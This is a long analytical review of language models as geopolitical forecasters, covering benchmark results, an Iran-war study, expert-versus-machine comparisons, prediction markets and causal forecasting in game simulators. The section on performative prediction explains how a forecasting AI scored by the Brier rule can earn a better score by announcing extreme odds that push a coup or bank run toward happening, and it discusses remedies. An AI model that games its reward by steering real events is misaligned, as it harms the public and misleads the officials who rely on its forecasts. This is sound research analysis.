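Two studies have broken down language models' forecasts by subject. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024, using news summaries. Eleven of the 12 did better on politics than on economics. OpenAI's o3, the best overall, scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics (lower is better). But the politics questions included when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate and whether a candidate's approval average would pass a certain level. Schedules and polls give forecasters more information on such questions than they would have about a secret decision to attack.

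The paper's conclusion that human experts were far ahead of every model rests on a faulty comparison. It compares the median of ten Metaculus Pros' scores across questions, 0.0225, with o3's average score, 0.1352. A few large misses can raise an average without changing the median, so a forecaster who gives 85 percent to each of ten events, eight of which happen, has a median score of 0.0225 but an average of 0.1625. The Pros' average was 0.1573. Because they answered only 157 of the questions, the averages don't show that o3 was better, but they remove the evidence that the Pros were far ahead. The paper breaks down only the models' scores by topic, so it cannot show on which topics the Pros were stronger.

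In the same test, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek left nine questions about China-Taiwan relations unanswered because of censorship in the company's official service. A government that relied on such a model would get no forecasts from it on one of the subjects it cared about most.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) used a larger set of questions but gave the models no news or search. It tested four Claude models and two smaller Qwen models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket's records. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes scored 0.216.

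Only 34 of the recent questions concerned geopolitics and 64 concerned politics:

| Model | Geopolitics | Politics | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.102 | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.138 | 0.165 | 0.189 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.143 | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.147 | 0.183 | 0.186 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.149 | 0.220 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.229 | 0.219 | 0.192 |

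Geopolitics was the best topic for four of the models and the worst for Claude Opus 4.6, whose overall score was close to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.1. The two models' scores on geopolitics differed by 0.127 over 34 questions, or about 4.3 points of squared error in total. Five questions on which one model was confidently right and the other confidently wrong would produce that difference. The study concludes that topic matters more than the choice of Claude model, but for geopolitics that conclusion depends on a few unexpected outcomes.

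It is also unclear whether 0.102 is a good score. If four of the 34 events had happened, a constant forecast of 12 percent would have scored 0.104. The study compares models with a constant forecast only for all topics combined, and it has no scores from traders or experts. Its protection against leakage is also incomplete, since three of the four Claude models have cutoffs after 30 June 2025, one as late as January 2026, and could have learned some of the answers in training. Opus 4.1, which has the best geopolitics score, has a cutoff of March 2025, so memory is a less likely explanation for its result.

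Researchers often use market prices as the human benchmark on such questions. *The knowability of the future* tested prices on about one million resolved contracts from four platforms, in twelve domains and with horizons from hours to years, and found them highly calibrated. Prices can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong in one domain. Suppose that 9,000 sports contracts and 1,000 war contracts all trade at 20 percent, and that 1,880 of the sports events and 120 of the wars happen. Overall, 20 percent of the events happen, so the prices look perfectly calibrated, although traders overestimated the chance of war by two thirds. A machine could improve on these prices by lowering the ones on wars, but not by shifting all of them equally.

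### Eleven moments in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models then in use. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested how five models reasoned about the war in its first days, when nobody knew the outcome. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and a mid-sized Qwen model.

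The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and 6 March, using news reports and interviews with five people in the Middle East about the events they remembered most vividly. For each moment, the models received articles that 12 international news outlets had published between 1 February and that moment. The pool grew from 158 articles at the first moment to 1,787 at the last. The researchers did not summarise or filter the articles, so the models had to handle repetition and contradiction, as an analyst would. When the text grew too long, the program dropped the oldest articles.

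At each moment the models gave probabilities for three to five questions about what would happen next, 42 questions in all. Two researchers extracted the probabilities from every response by hand. An event counted as having happened if it occurred by the time of writing in mid-March, at least a week after the question. The score was one minus the average gap between forecast and outcome, so perfect forecasts score 1 and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5.

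| Theme | Questions | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | Will the United States strike Iranian territory? | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries | 13 | Will NATO become involved? | 0.67 |
| Economic shock | 9 | Will Qatar's halt in gas production cause shortages abroad? | 0.79 |
| Political signals | 7 | Will Iran's new leadership escalate instead of negotiating? | 0.67 |

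The average across all themes was 0.72. The models did best on the questions about Qatar's gas (0.85) and worst on the 3 March questions about whether the war would draw in more countries (0.55). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35 on the latter, worse than if it had answered 50 percent each time. Li, Li and Zhou attribute the pattern to the structure of the problems. An attack on a gas plant cuts supply, buyers bid for what remains, and prices rise. An alliance or a new leader under fire can respond in several ways, each depending on what others do.

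In their written answers, the models disagreed about how to read politicians, much as people do. Before the strikes, mediators from Oman were reporting progress in talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini treated the military build-up mainly as a bargaining tool and gave diplomacy a higher chance. Claude argued that a deployment on that scale had created its own momentum, and gave diplomacy a much lower chance. A few days later, Gemini rated British involvement as fairly likely, partly because the opposition politician Nigel Farage and others were calling for it. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to Britain having stayed out of the first strikes and having no warships in the Gulf.

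The models also revised their forecasts of how long the war would last. Before the strikes, they predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution. By 6 March, they mostly predicted a fragile pause in four to eight weeks and no lasting settlement for months or years. None predicted a world war at any point.

The gap between economics and politics is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. They cover only nine economic questions and a few more political ones, all from one week of one war. Some of the economic questions were also easy. One, after attacks on oil tankers, was whether the attacks could lead to significant volatility in oil prices. The political questions were vaguer, such as whether the overall intensity of the conflict could begin to decrease. Hardly any of them would pass Tetlock's clairvoyance test, since someone who could see the future would still have to ask, for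 instance, what "begin to decrease" meant.

The scoring rule also rewards exaggeration, as the Brier Index does on a single question, and the paper warns that assertive answers can inflate a model's score. It favours a model that leans toward Yes if most of the events happened. If 30 of the 42 events had happened, a forecaster that always answered 100 percent would have scored 0.71, about the same as the models.

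Some later information probably also reached the models. Claude's answer for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. The researchers collected full articles from live web pages, which outlets may have updated. The questions could also give hints, because the researchers wrote them after following the war's first weeks. One question for 27 February asks what the announcement of Operation Epic Fury means, which reveals that an operation had been announced.

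Most importantly, the study has no human baseline. Nobody gave the same articles and questions to superforecasters, or even to attentive newspaper readers, so a score of 0.67 on political signals could be better or worse than theirs. Li, Li and Zhou treat their scores as supporting evidence in a study of how models reason, and the scores don't justify stronger claims.

### Political scientists, a crowd and three machines

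Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), which reports a July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists, includes both human and machine forecasts of politics, though most of the outcomes are still open. The forecasts cover an index of possible threats to American democracy, such as the blocking of a court order or the prosecution of a leading opposition politician. Forecasters on Metaculus had been estimating the probability of these events since December 2025, for both 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. Three companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, supplied machine forecasts for the same questions.

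The political scientists answered only six of the questions. They had been too pessimistic in earlier surveys, so Bright Line Watch lowered their median forecasts to match how often the bad events they had predicted came true. Everyone roughly agreed on several of the six. For example, all put the chance that the government would suspend habeas corpus in 2027–2028 (the right to challenge detention in court) at between 4 and 11 percent.

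Forecasts for the November 2026 elections differed most on whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede. The political scientists' adjusted forecast was 14 percent and the Metaculus crowd's was 17 percent, while the machine forecasts were 26, 37 and 42 percent. The crowd forecast a 45 percent chance that officials would order law enforcement to ignore a court ruling in 2027–2028, while the adjusted expert forecast and the machine forecasts were between 11 and 24 percent.

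The machine forecasters were most useful for finding events that had already happened. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign while on active duty or within some months of leaving the service. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed on 20 January to run for Congress, soon enough after leaving to count. Preseen gave 100 percent and FutureSearch 99, both citing Lacore, while the Metaculus crowd was still at 7 percent when the question resolved Yes. FutureSearch also found a government contract worth over $100 million for a company that had given $1 million to a political group linked to the president. The contract settled another question, on which the crowd had been at 13 percent.

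But the same habit produced false alarms. Preseen gave a 98 percent chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the crowd gave 3 percent. Bright Line Watch judged that the evidence Preseen cited did not meet the criteria. On three other questions, at least one machine gave a high probability because it read existing evidence in a way that Bright Line Watch did not accept. The machines were right in two of six such disagreements. They also found cases that led Metaculus to cancel a seventh question because its criteria were badly written.

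These disputes explain much of the difference between the machines and the crowd on 2025–2026, where their forecasts had a correlation of 0.30. For 2027–2028, when nothing could have happened yet, the correlation was 0.88, though both could still be wrong. The crowd also had eight more weeks of news than Mantic, because Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and the crowd's to 11 August. The 2025–2026 questions close on 31 December, and the forecasts can then be scored. But the questions all concern one president and one Congress, so the forecasts will tend to be right or wrong together.

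### Specialised systems

Some researchers have built tests just for geopolitics. MIRAI (2024) tests agents that query structured databases of international events and forecast new ones over short and long horizons. ThinkTank-ME (2026) covers events in the Middle East and argues for combining several expert models. UNBench tests how well models predict votes in the UN Security Council. Unlike most decisions to go to war, these votes come with decades of records and public statements.

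Li, Li and Zhou object that tests like these usually give a model a fixed set of facts and ask for one answer, so they do not show how it revises a forecast as news arrives. Forecasting a war consists mostly of such revision. EvolveCast, another study they cite, found that models change their forecasts too little and inconsistently when given new evidence. A system that leads all other models on a geopolitical benchmark may still never have been compared with people who update their forecasts every day.

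### Reading widely and judging intentions

The best-supported advantage of machine forecasters is their ability to find public information that people overlook. In the Lacore case, two of them found a fact that a motivated crowd had missed for about half a year. Preseen's use of Amharic election results in the Metaculus Cup is another example. This ability helps most when the answer is already public, for example in an obscure filing or a foreign-language notice, and less when the outcome depends on a conversation in a presidential office.

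Machines probably also have an advantage in consistency. More than half of the gains from the Good Judgment Project's training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise, meaning random scatter in people's forecasts, according to Mellers and colleagues. A company can reduce the scatter in a machine's forecasts by paying for more runs, so part of what made superforecasters good is now cheap. More runs don't correct misreadings that all the runs share.

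The argument that people forecast better than machines rests on questions involving intentions, rare events and sparse data. It is reasonable, since people know which historical comparison fits and can react to an unusual cue that no model includes. Mellers and colleagues list both as human strengths, alongside weaknesses such as neglect of base rates. But there is little direct evidence for the argument. The models that failed in 2019 were statistical ones that could not process news reports. The Iran study found language models weaker on intentions than on gas prices, but people may be too. The 2024 study did compare a machine directly with people, and the machine did worse on security and defence, but it is now several generations old.

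The dispute is hardest to settle for rare events. Suppose each of many possible coups has a 2 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 2 percent while another says 6. The second overstates the danger threefold, which could change what a government spends on preparing for it. Yet their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0016, and it would take about 190 independent questions for a gap that small to reach the usual level of statistical significance. In a set of 34 such questions, there is an even chance that no coup would happen, and a forecaster who had said 0 percent every time would then score better than both.

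## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Using the Brier score to judge a forecast means assuming that the forecast does not affect whether a coup or an invasion happens. That assumption is safe when few people read the forecast, but a forecast can change what generals, voters or depositors do if they read it. Social scientists call this effect reflexivity.

A forecast can help prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes a 70 percent chance that one country will invade its neighbour by the summer. In response, the neighbour calls up its reserves, its allies send troops, and the would-be attacker drops the plan. A forecast can also help cause the event. Depositors who read that a bank run is likely may hurry to withdraw their money before everyone else, and a bank that could have met ordinary withdrawals runs out of cash. A forecast can affect a coup in the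 same way, because officers who are unsure which side will win may join the side they expect others to join.

In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) argues that whether a forecast defeats or fulfils itself depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Drivers avoid a road they expect to be jammed, so forecasting a jam can prevent it. In Palacio-Vera's model, when people copy one another, as depositors do, a prediction they fully believe can come true even if it would have been wrong had no one announced it.

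### Whether a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because the public's reaction could undo them. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied market prices, and Herbert Simon replied with a study of how polls affect elections.

Both replies used a theorem from topology, but for a probability the argument can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the announced forecast, and the vertical axis is the true chance that results from announcing it. When the forecast is 0 percent, the true chance cannot be lower, and when it is 100 percent, the true chance cannot be higher. If the true chance never jumps as the forecast goes from 0 to 100 percent, its curve must meet the diagonal line on which the two numbers are equal. At that point the forecast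 is correct even after people have reacted to it.

The proof does not show where the point is. Palacio-Vera notes that finding it requires knowing how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) showed that in a broader model of an economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

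The argument also fails when the true chance jumps in response to the forecast. Suppose allies send troops whenever the forecast of an invasion reaches 50 percent, which cuts the true chance from 60 percent to 20. Any forecast of 50 percent or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing between forecasts at random. Here, the forecaster would announce 49 percent about three times in four and 51 percent otherwise. Invasions would follow about half the time, as forecast, although the true chance would be 60 percent whenever the forecast was 49.

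### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences its own target, as when a bank judges a borrower risky, charges a high interest rate and so makes a default more likely. They also defined two goals for a forecaster. A forecast is stable if, once people have reacted to it, no other forecast would fit the outcomes better. A forecast is optimal if it has the best expected score when each possible forecast is scored on the outcomes it would produce. The two are the same if forecasts have no effects. Under the Brier score, the stable forecast on a yes-or-no question is the self-consistent one, where the announced probability equals the event's true chance after the announcement.

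In the invasion example, suppose the allies' response is gradual. The chance of an invasion is 60 percent if they stay at home and 20 percent if they send troops, and a published forecast of *p* leads them to send troops with probability *p*. The true chance is then 0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), or

true chance = 0.6 − 0.4*p*

The stable forecast solves *p* = 0.6 − 0.4*p*, which gives 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. To find the optimal forecast, put the true chance into the formula for the expected Brier score, which becomes

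0.6 − 1.6*p* + 1.8*p*²

The expected score is lowest at a forecast of 1.6/3.6, or about 0.44, when the true chance is 0.42. The best-scoring forecast therefore slightly overstates the danger, which brings in a few more troops and pushes the true chance further from 50 percent, where outcomes are hardest to predict. The expected score improves only from 0.2449 to 0.2444.

A self-fulfilling forecast can offer a much larger gain. Suppose a coup has an 80 percent chance if a wavering garrison joins the plotters and a 20 percent chance if it stays loyal, and the garrison joins with probability *p* after reading a forecast of *p*. The true chance is then

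true chance = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

The only honest forecast is 0.5, which has the worst expected score, 0.25 (lower scores are better). The expected score for any forecast *p* is 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*². Announcing 0 or 1 gives an expected score of 0.20, although announcing 1 makes the coup four times as likely as announcing 0.

A system that repeatedly adjusted its forecast to match how often coups followed would move toward the honest forecast. If it first announced 80 percent, coups would follow 68 percent of the time. It would then announce 68 percent, coups would follow 61 percent of the time, and the forecast would eventually settle at 50 percent. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of ordinary learning methods reaches stable forecasts in this way. A system that instead tried different announcements and kept whichever scored best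 would learn to announce 0 or 100 percent.

### When a system gains by moving events

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, a best-scoring forecast other than 0% or 100% is almost never honest.

In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all honest because publishing any of them makes the true chance of a run match it. The 10 and 90 percent forecasts both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that makes a run less likely. Under the example's formula, the AI gets its best expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true chance to about 95 percent.

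A system can gain in this way only if its forecasts influence events and its reward depends on the outcomes they influence. If raising a forecast by ten points raises the true chance by only a tenth of a point, a forecaster who thinks an event is about 80 percent likely could gain only about 0.00001 Brier points by exaggerating. But if raising the forecast by one point raises the true chance by more than half a point, as in the coup example, the best-scoring forecast is always 0 or 100 percent.

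Current benchmarks barely meet these conditions. Hardly anyone in power reads a bot's forecast before the question closes, and Metaculus hides its bots' forecasts from the Pros they compete against. ForecastBench's dataset questions cover subjects such as next month's temperature, which a bot's forecast would not change. In training, projects such as OpenForecaster reward a model for its forecasts on questions that have already resolved, so those forecasts cannot change the answers.

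### What wide use would change

Astral Codex Ten predicted in July 2026 that businesses, political consultants and perhaps defence analysts would start consulting machine forecasters. If they do, some good warnings will look like bad forecasts. In the invasion example, publishing a forecast of 90 percent would cut the true chance from 60 percent to 24. The forecast's expected Brier score would be 0.62, far worse than the score from always forecasting 50 percent. An agency that chose forecasters by score would drop the one that gave this warning. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the same problem with epidemics, where a forecast can prompt measures that slow the disease, making the forecast look wrong.

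Many decision-makers may also consult the same model. If two rival governments both use a model that puts the chance of war 20 points too high, both may mobilise, and each may take the other's mobilisation as proof that the model was right. If they had asked different analysts, one analyst's mistake would have affected only one side. Astral Codex Ten suggests that having hundreds of AI agents bet on each question could bring the error close to the minimum possible, but agents that run on the same few models and read the same news would share many mistakes.

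This danger is theoretical rather than observed. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) also warns that superforecasting could become self-fulfilling, but gives no example. In a well-known case from the computer industry, Gordon Moore said that his forecast of steady progress in chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because firms feared falling behind it (quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Harford also worries that the world's most powerful companies would control the forecasting systems. Such companies may be able to make some of their own predictions come true.

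### Prices that people and machines read

Prediction markets already publish forecasts to a large audience. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump on 27 June 2024, Polymarket's odds that Biden would leave the race rose from about 19 percent to about 50 percent by the next day, and he withdrew in July. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that a price like this gives donors, journalists and party leaders a common reference point, which can speed up the collapse it predicts. But the same people had also watched the debate and seen the polls. Nechepurenko acknowledges that nobody has separated the effect of prices from their influence, so the size of that effect is unknown.

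The evidence for self-defeating election forecasts is no better. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75 percent chance on the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum, but Remain lost. Confidence in a win may have kept some Remain supporters at home, or the forecast may simply have been wrong.

Machine forecasters now read market prices and trade on them. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) explains that trading on a forecast in financial markets tends to remove the opportunity, because buying a cheap asset raises its price. In a prediction market on a war, trading can correct the price without affecting the war, so a good bot improves the forecast for everyone else.

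Bots that rely on the price can also preserve its errors. Suppose the news justifies 40 percent, and one large purchase lifts the price from 40 to 60. Bots that average the price with their own reading of the news would forecast 50 and sell until the price fell to 50. They would then forecast 45 and keep selling, moving the price back toward 40. Bots that copied the price would leave it at 60, and their matching forecasts would look like independent confirmation.

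Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how long a bet's effect on a market's price lasts. In each of 817 markets on Manifold, where traders' winnings could at the time go only to charity, they randomly chose to bet the price up five points, bet it down five points, or do nothing. Prices moved back fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly, and the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars gave similar results.

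Markets recovered better from manipulation when they had more traders or a counterpart on another platform, which gave traders an outside estimate. Independent machine forecasts might therefore make a thin market harder to manipulate, but forecasts copied from that market's price would not.

A thin market can also mislead journalists. The Thai newspaper site bangkokbiznews reported in a 2026 article on political betting that one Polymarket user bet more than $44,000 on Matt Mahan in the race for governor of California. The price rose to 96 percent while Mahan had about 4 percent support in the polls. Other traders pushed it back down, but news outlets had already reported a surge of support. The bettor may have sincerely believed in Mahan. The site also reported that a few hundred dollars could move some small Kalshi markets by ten points.

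A government planning a surprise attack could use the same method to lower the apparent chance of war. If a rival's forecasting system gave the market price half the weight, pushing the price down by ten points would lower the system's forecast by five points. This case is still hypothetical, but similar worries go back at least to the Policy Analysis Market, a project the US government cancelled in 2003. Critics feared that terrorists would trade on it to distract attention from their real targets. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the market would not have taken bets on where or when terrorists would strike.

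People with money at stake have already tried to change how a question resolves. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes reporting that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem on 10 March 2026. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. People who stood to lose demanded that Fabian report that the missile was intercepted, and one threatened Fabian's life. Fabian refused. If the pressure had worked, every forecaster on that question would have been scored against a false record.

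Prices may also reveal secrets. Overton and Pan (2026) report in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* that bets on a war with Iran surged about an hour before the American strikes began. If the traders knew about the plan, a machine monitoring the market could have warned Tehran. That would be reflexivity of the first kind, in which a target reads the forecast and takes cover or strikes first.

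### Remedies and their costs

Keeping forecasts private is the simplest remedy. A forecast that only a few officials see will not start a bank run unless it leaks. But officials who see a private forecast of an invasion may still act on it and prevent the invasion. The public also loses the warning, and outsiders cannot check the forecaster's record until someone releases the old forecasts.

Forecasters can account for officials' reactions by making forecasts conditional on policy. In the invasion example, the forecaster would give a 60 percent chance of invasion if the allies stay at home and 20 percent if they send troops. Both numbers stay correct whichever policy the allies choose after reading them. Only one of the policies will happen, so the other forecast can't be scored. The numbers would be wrong if the attacker read them and changed plans.

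Another option is to reward a system only for forecasts that cannot affect the outcome. A forecasting service could seal a random tenth of its forecasts until the questions resolve and train the system on those alone. The system would not be able to improve its score by calling a coup certain and so drawing people into it, because nobody would read the forecast in time. The drawbacks are that nobody could use the sealed forecasts and the system would learn from only a tenth of the data. Scoring it only on subjects such as the weather would make sealing unnecessary, but skill at forecasting the weather may not carry over to wars.

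Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the rule's designer wants, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes become very uneven, so the same error might cost a human expert millions of dollars near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast that close to honesty.

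*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proposes auditing forecasters and penalizing those who fail. For a war that never started, the auditor would have to estimate how likely it would have been if nobody had published the forecast, which may be as hard as answering the original question.

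## Using machine forecasts in strategic decisions

Officials who read that an invasion or a coup is likely have to decide whether to act. A more accurate forecast helps them only if it leads to a better choice, and that depends on the downsides of acting and how much harm it prevents.

### What accuracy is worth

Suppose that evacuating an embassy costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 10 units if the city falls. If the staff stay, the expected loss is 10 times the probability that the city falls, so evacuating is the better choice when that probability is above 10 percent. The staff should therefore stay if the probability is 8 percent and leave if it is 12 percent.

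As with rare coups, the Brier score barely reflects this difference. Forecasting 8 percent when the risk is 12 percent worsens a forecaster's score by only 0.0016 on average. Forecasting 40 percent when the risk is 60 percent worsens it by 0.04, 25 times as much, yet the ambassador should evacuate at either probability.

The Brier score in effect averages over decision-makers with every possible threshold for acting. Only someone whose threshold lies between the forecast *f* and the true chance *q* makes the wrong choice. The expected loss from that mistake, as a share of the loss at stake, is the distance between the threshold and *q*. If thresholds lie evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the average loss is (*f* − *q*)²/2, which is half the Brier penalty. Governments facing wars and coups often have low thresholds because the potential losses are large, so the accuracy of forecasts near 5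 or 10 percent matters more to them than an average score suggests.

Suppose a government has 100 embassies, each with a 10 percent risk as far as anyone can tell. Evacuating all of them costs 100 units, and evacuating none has an expected loss of 100. A better forecaster sorts them into 50 with a 4 percent risk and 50 with a 16 percent risk. The government then evacuates only the second group, at a cost of 50 and an expected loss of 20 at the other embassies, and saves 30 units. The forecaster's Brier score improves by only 0.0036. Sorting events with a 50 percent risk into equal groups at 40 and 60 percent would improve the score by 0.01 but save this government nothing, because it would evacuate at either risk.

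Small forecast errors near the threshold do little harm. Keeping the staff in place on a forecast of 8 percent when the risk is 12 percent raises the average loss by 0.2 units, compared with 2 units when the forecast is 3 percent and the risk is 30 percent.

Low probabilities may be a weak point for language models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They saved 15 cities at two points each and ran every saved game forward 1,000 times to measure how often each event followed. On 940 questions about events with a true chance of 5 percent or less, the true chance averaged 1.5 percent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. An official who can spend 1 unit to prevent a loss of 10 should act only if the chance of the loss is above 10 percent. If a model forecast 12 percent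 for an event with a true chance of 1.5 percent, the official would spend 1 unit to avert an expected loss of 0.15.

The test probably overstates the problem. The researchers picked questions about unlikely events. A forecaster who could not tell a 1 percent risk from a 15 percent one would answer somewhere in between, which would look too high on those questions. The models also used little reasoning and did no research, unlike the systems that lead the tournaments. More capable models overestimated less.

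Few actions work as completely as the evacuation in the example. Suppose sending troops costs 1 unit and halves the chance of an invasion that would cost 10. Sending them then averts an average of only 5 units for each invasion that would otherwise have happened, so the threshold for acting rises to 20 percent. Officials therefore need to know how much their action would change the probability.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

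A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if the opposition wins the next election. A causal forecast estimates how much the first event would change the probability of the second. Alexander gives an example of how the two can differ. The Democrats may win the 2026 elections because the economy is already bad, and the bad economy may last into 2027. The conditional forecast "if the Democrats win, the economy will probably be bad" would then be correct, even though their victory did not harm the economy.

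Sanctions raise the same difficulty, because governments tend to impose them when war already looks likely. Suppose that half of all crises are severe and half are mild:

| Crisis | Share of cases with sanctions | Chance of war with sanctions | Chance of war without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mild | 20% | 5% | 10% |

In this example, sanctions lower the chance of war from 40 to 30 percent in severe crises and from 10 to 5 percent in the others. But 80 percent of the crises with sanctions are severe, compared with 20 percent of those without, so the chance of war is 25 percent with sanctions (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5) and 16 percent without (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10). A perfectly accurate conditional forecaster would report those two figures, and a minister might wrongly conclude that sanctions cause wars. If governments imposed sanctions in every crisis, the overall chance of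 war would be 17.5 percent, compared with 25 percent if they never did.

The remedy is to forecast each kind of crisis separately and then combine the results. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people to forecast, but Alexander points out that they may add only modestly to a machine's running costs. At least one company tries something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the list of factors leaves out one that matters, such as the secret intelligence that led a government to impose the sanctions.

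FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts, but there is little evidence that these are accurate. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Alexander gives no scores. The specialists Alexander interviewed thought the machines were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected them to improve gradually. They would not guess how the machines compared with an average smart person. The institute was planning a benchmark that would measure this ability better within a few months.

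### Replaying the same world

Nobody can observe both what happened after a government imposed sanctions and what would have happened without them. A computer game can show both outcomes. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in an earlier paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, used Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization in which several civilizations compete for territory. They stopped each game at turn 60 and gave the models a written report on every civilization's cities, treasury, technology and past events. They then copied the saved game, changed one thing and played on. They switched a civilization's government to a republic in one experiment and gave it 500 gold in the other.

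For nine models, the researchers compared forecasts made before and after the models learned of the change. The revised forecasts were closer to the altered game's outcomes, by 0.029 to 0.057 Brier points for the switch to a republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the change involving gold. But a forecast revised in the right direction can still be poor. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the unaltered game and 0.360 after the switch to a republic, worse than always answering 50 percent. Adding a meaningless "if" clause barely changed its score, so the question's wording did not explain the worse result. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations, too small for a full test.

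The larger November study replayed eight Freeciv games 1,000 times each. The models forecast an event, learned one true fact about what happened after turn 60, and then forecast the event again. When the fact should have changed the forecast by more than five points, the models moved it in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so often that, on average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

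The models' starting forecasts were a bigger problem. After the update, the models' average squared distance from the true probability was 0.119. A forecaster who knew the event's true probability before the new fact and ignored that fact would have scored 0.015. Forecasting from the frequency of similar events in the other games scored 0.064, better than every model. A minister asking what sanctions would change should therefore first check whether the system's forecast without sanctions is accurate.

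Lee and colleagues also tested interventions in an epidemic simulator, with four regions of 5,000 people and diseases of differing infectiousness. On day 21, a quarter, half or 90 percent of people received a vaccine that cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95 percent. The language models forecast how many new infections would follow by days 40 and 60. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same information. Where a reliable model of the mechanism exists, officials would do better to use it than a language model's forecast.

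Neither simulator includes a human opponent who plans around sanctions, which is what makes sanctions hard to forecast. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that skill in such a game may not carry over to adaptive adversaries. Their study also lacks a useful human baseline. In a pilot, ten members of the public answered 24 Freeciv questions, and their average forecast was about as accurate as giving every possible answer equal probability.

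### People working with machines

Officials can usually consult both people and machines. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot makes ordinary people better forecasters. On 21 November 2023, people recruited online forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea and the exchange rate of the rouble. The researchers analysed 991 of them, randomly assigned to three groups. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that would not give forecasts.

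The average error, scaled to make the six questions comparable, was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24 percent lower) and 0.64 with the deliberately bad one (28 percent lower). The bad assistant's own forecasts were less accurate than the good one's on all six questions, usually by a wide margin. On the question about migrants, the bad assistant's forecast was 471 percent too high and the good one's was 20 percent too high. Yet people who consulted the bad assistant did just as well overall.

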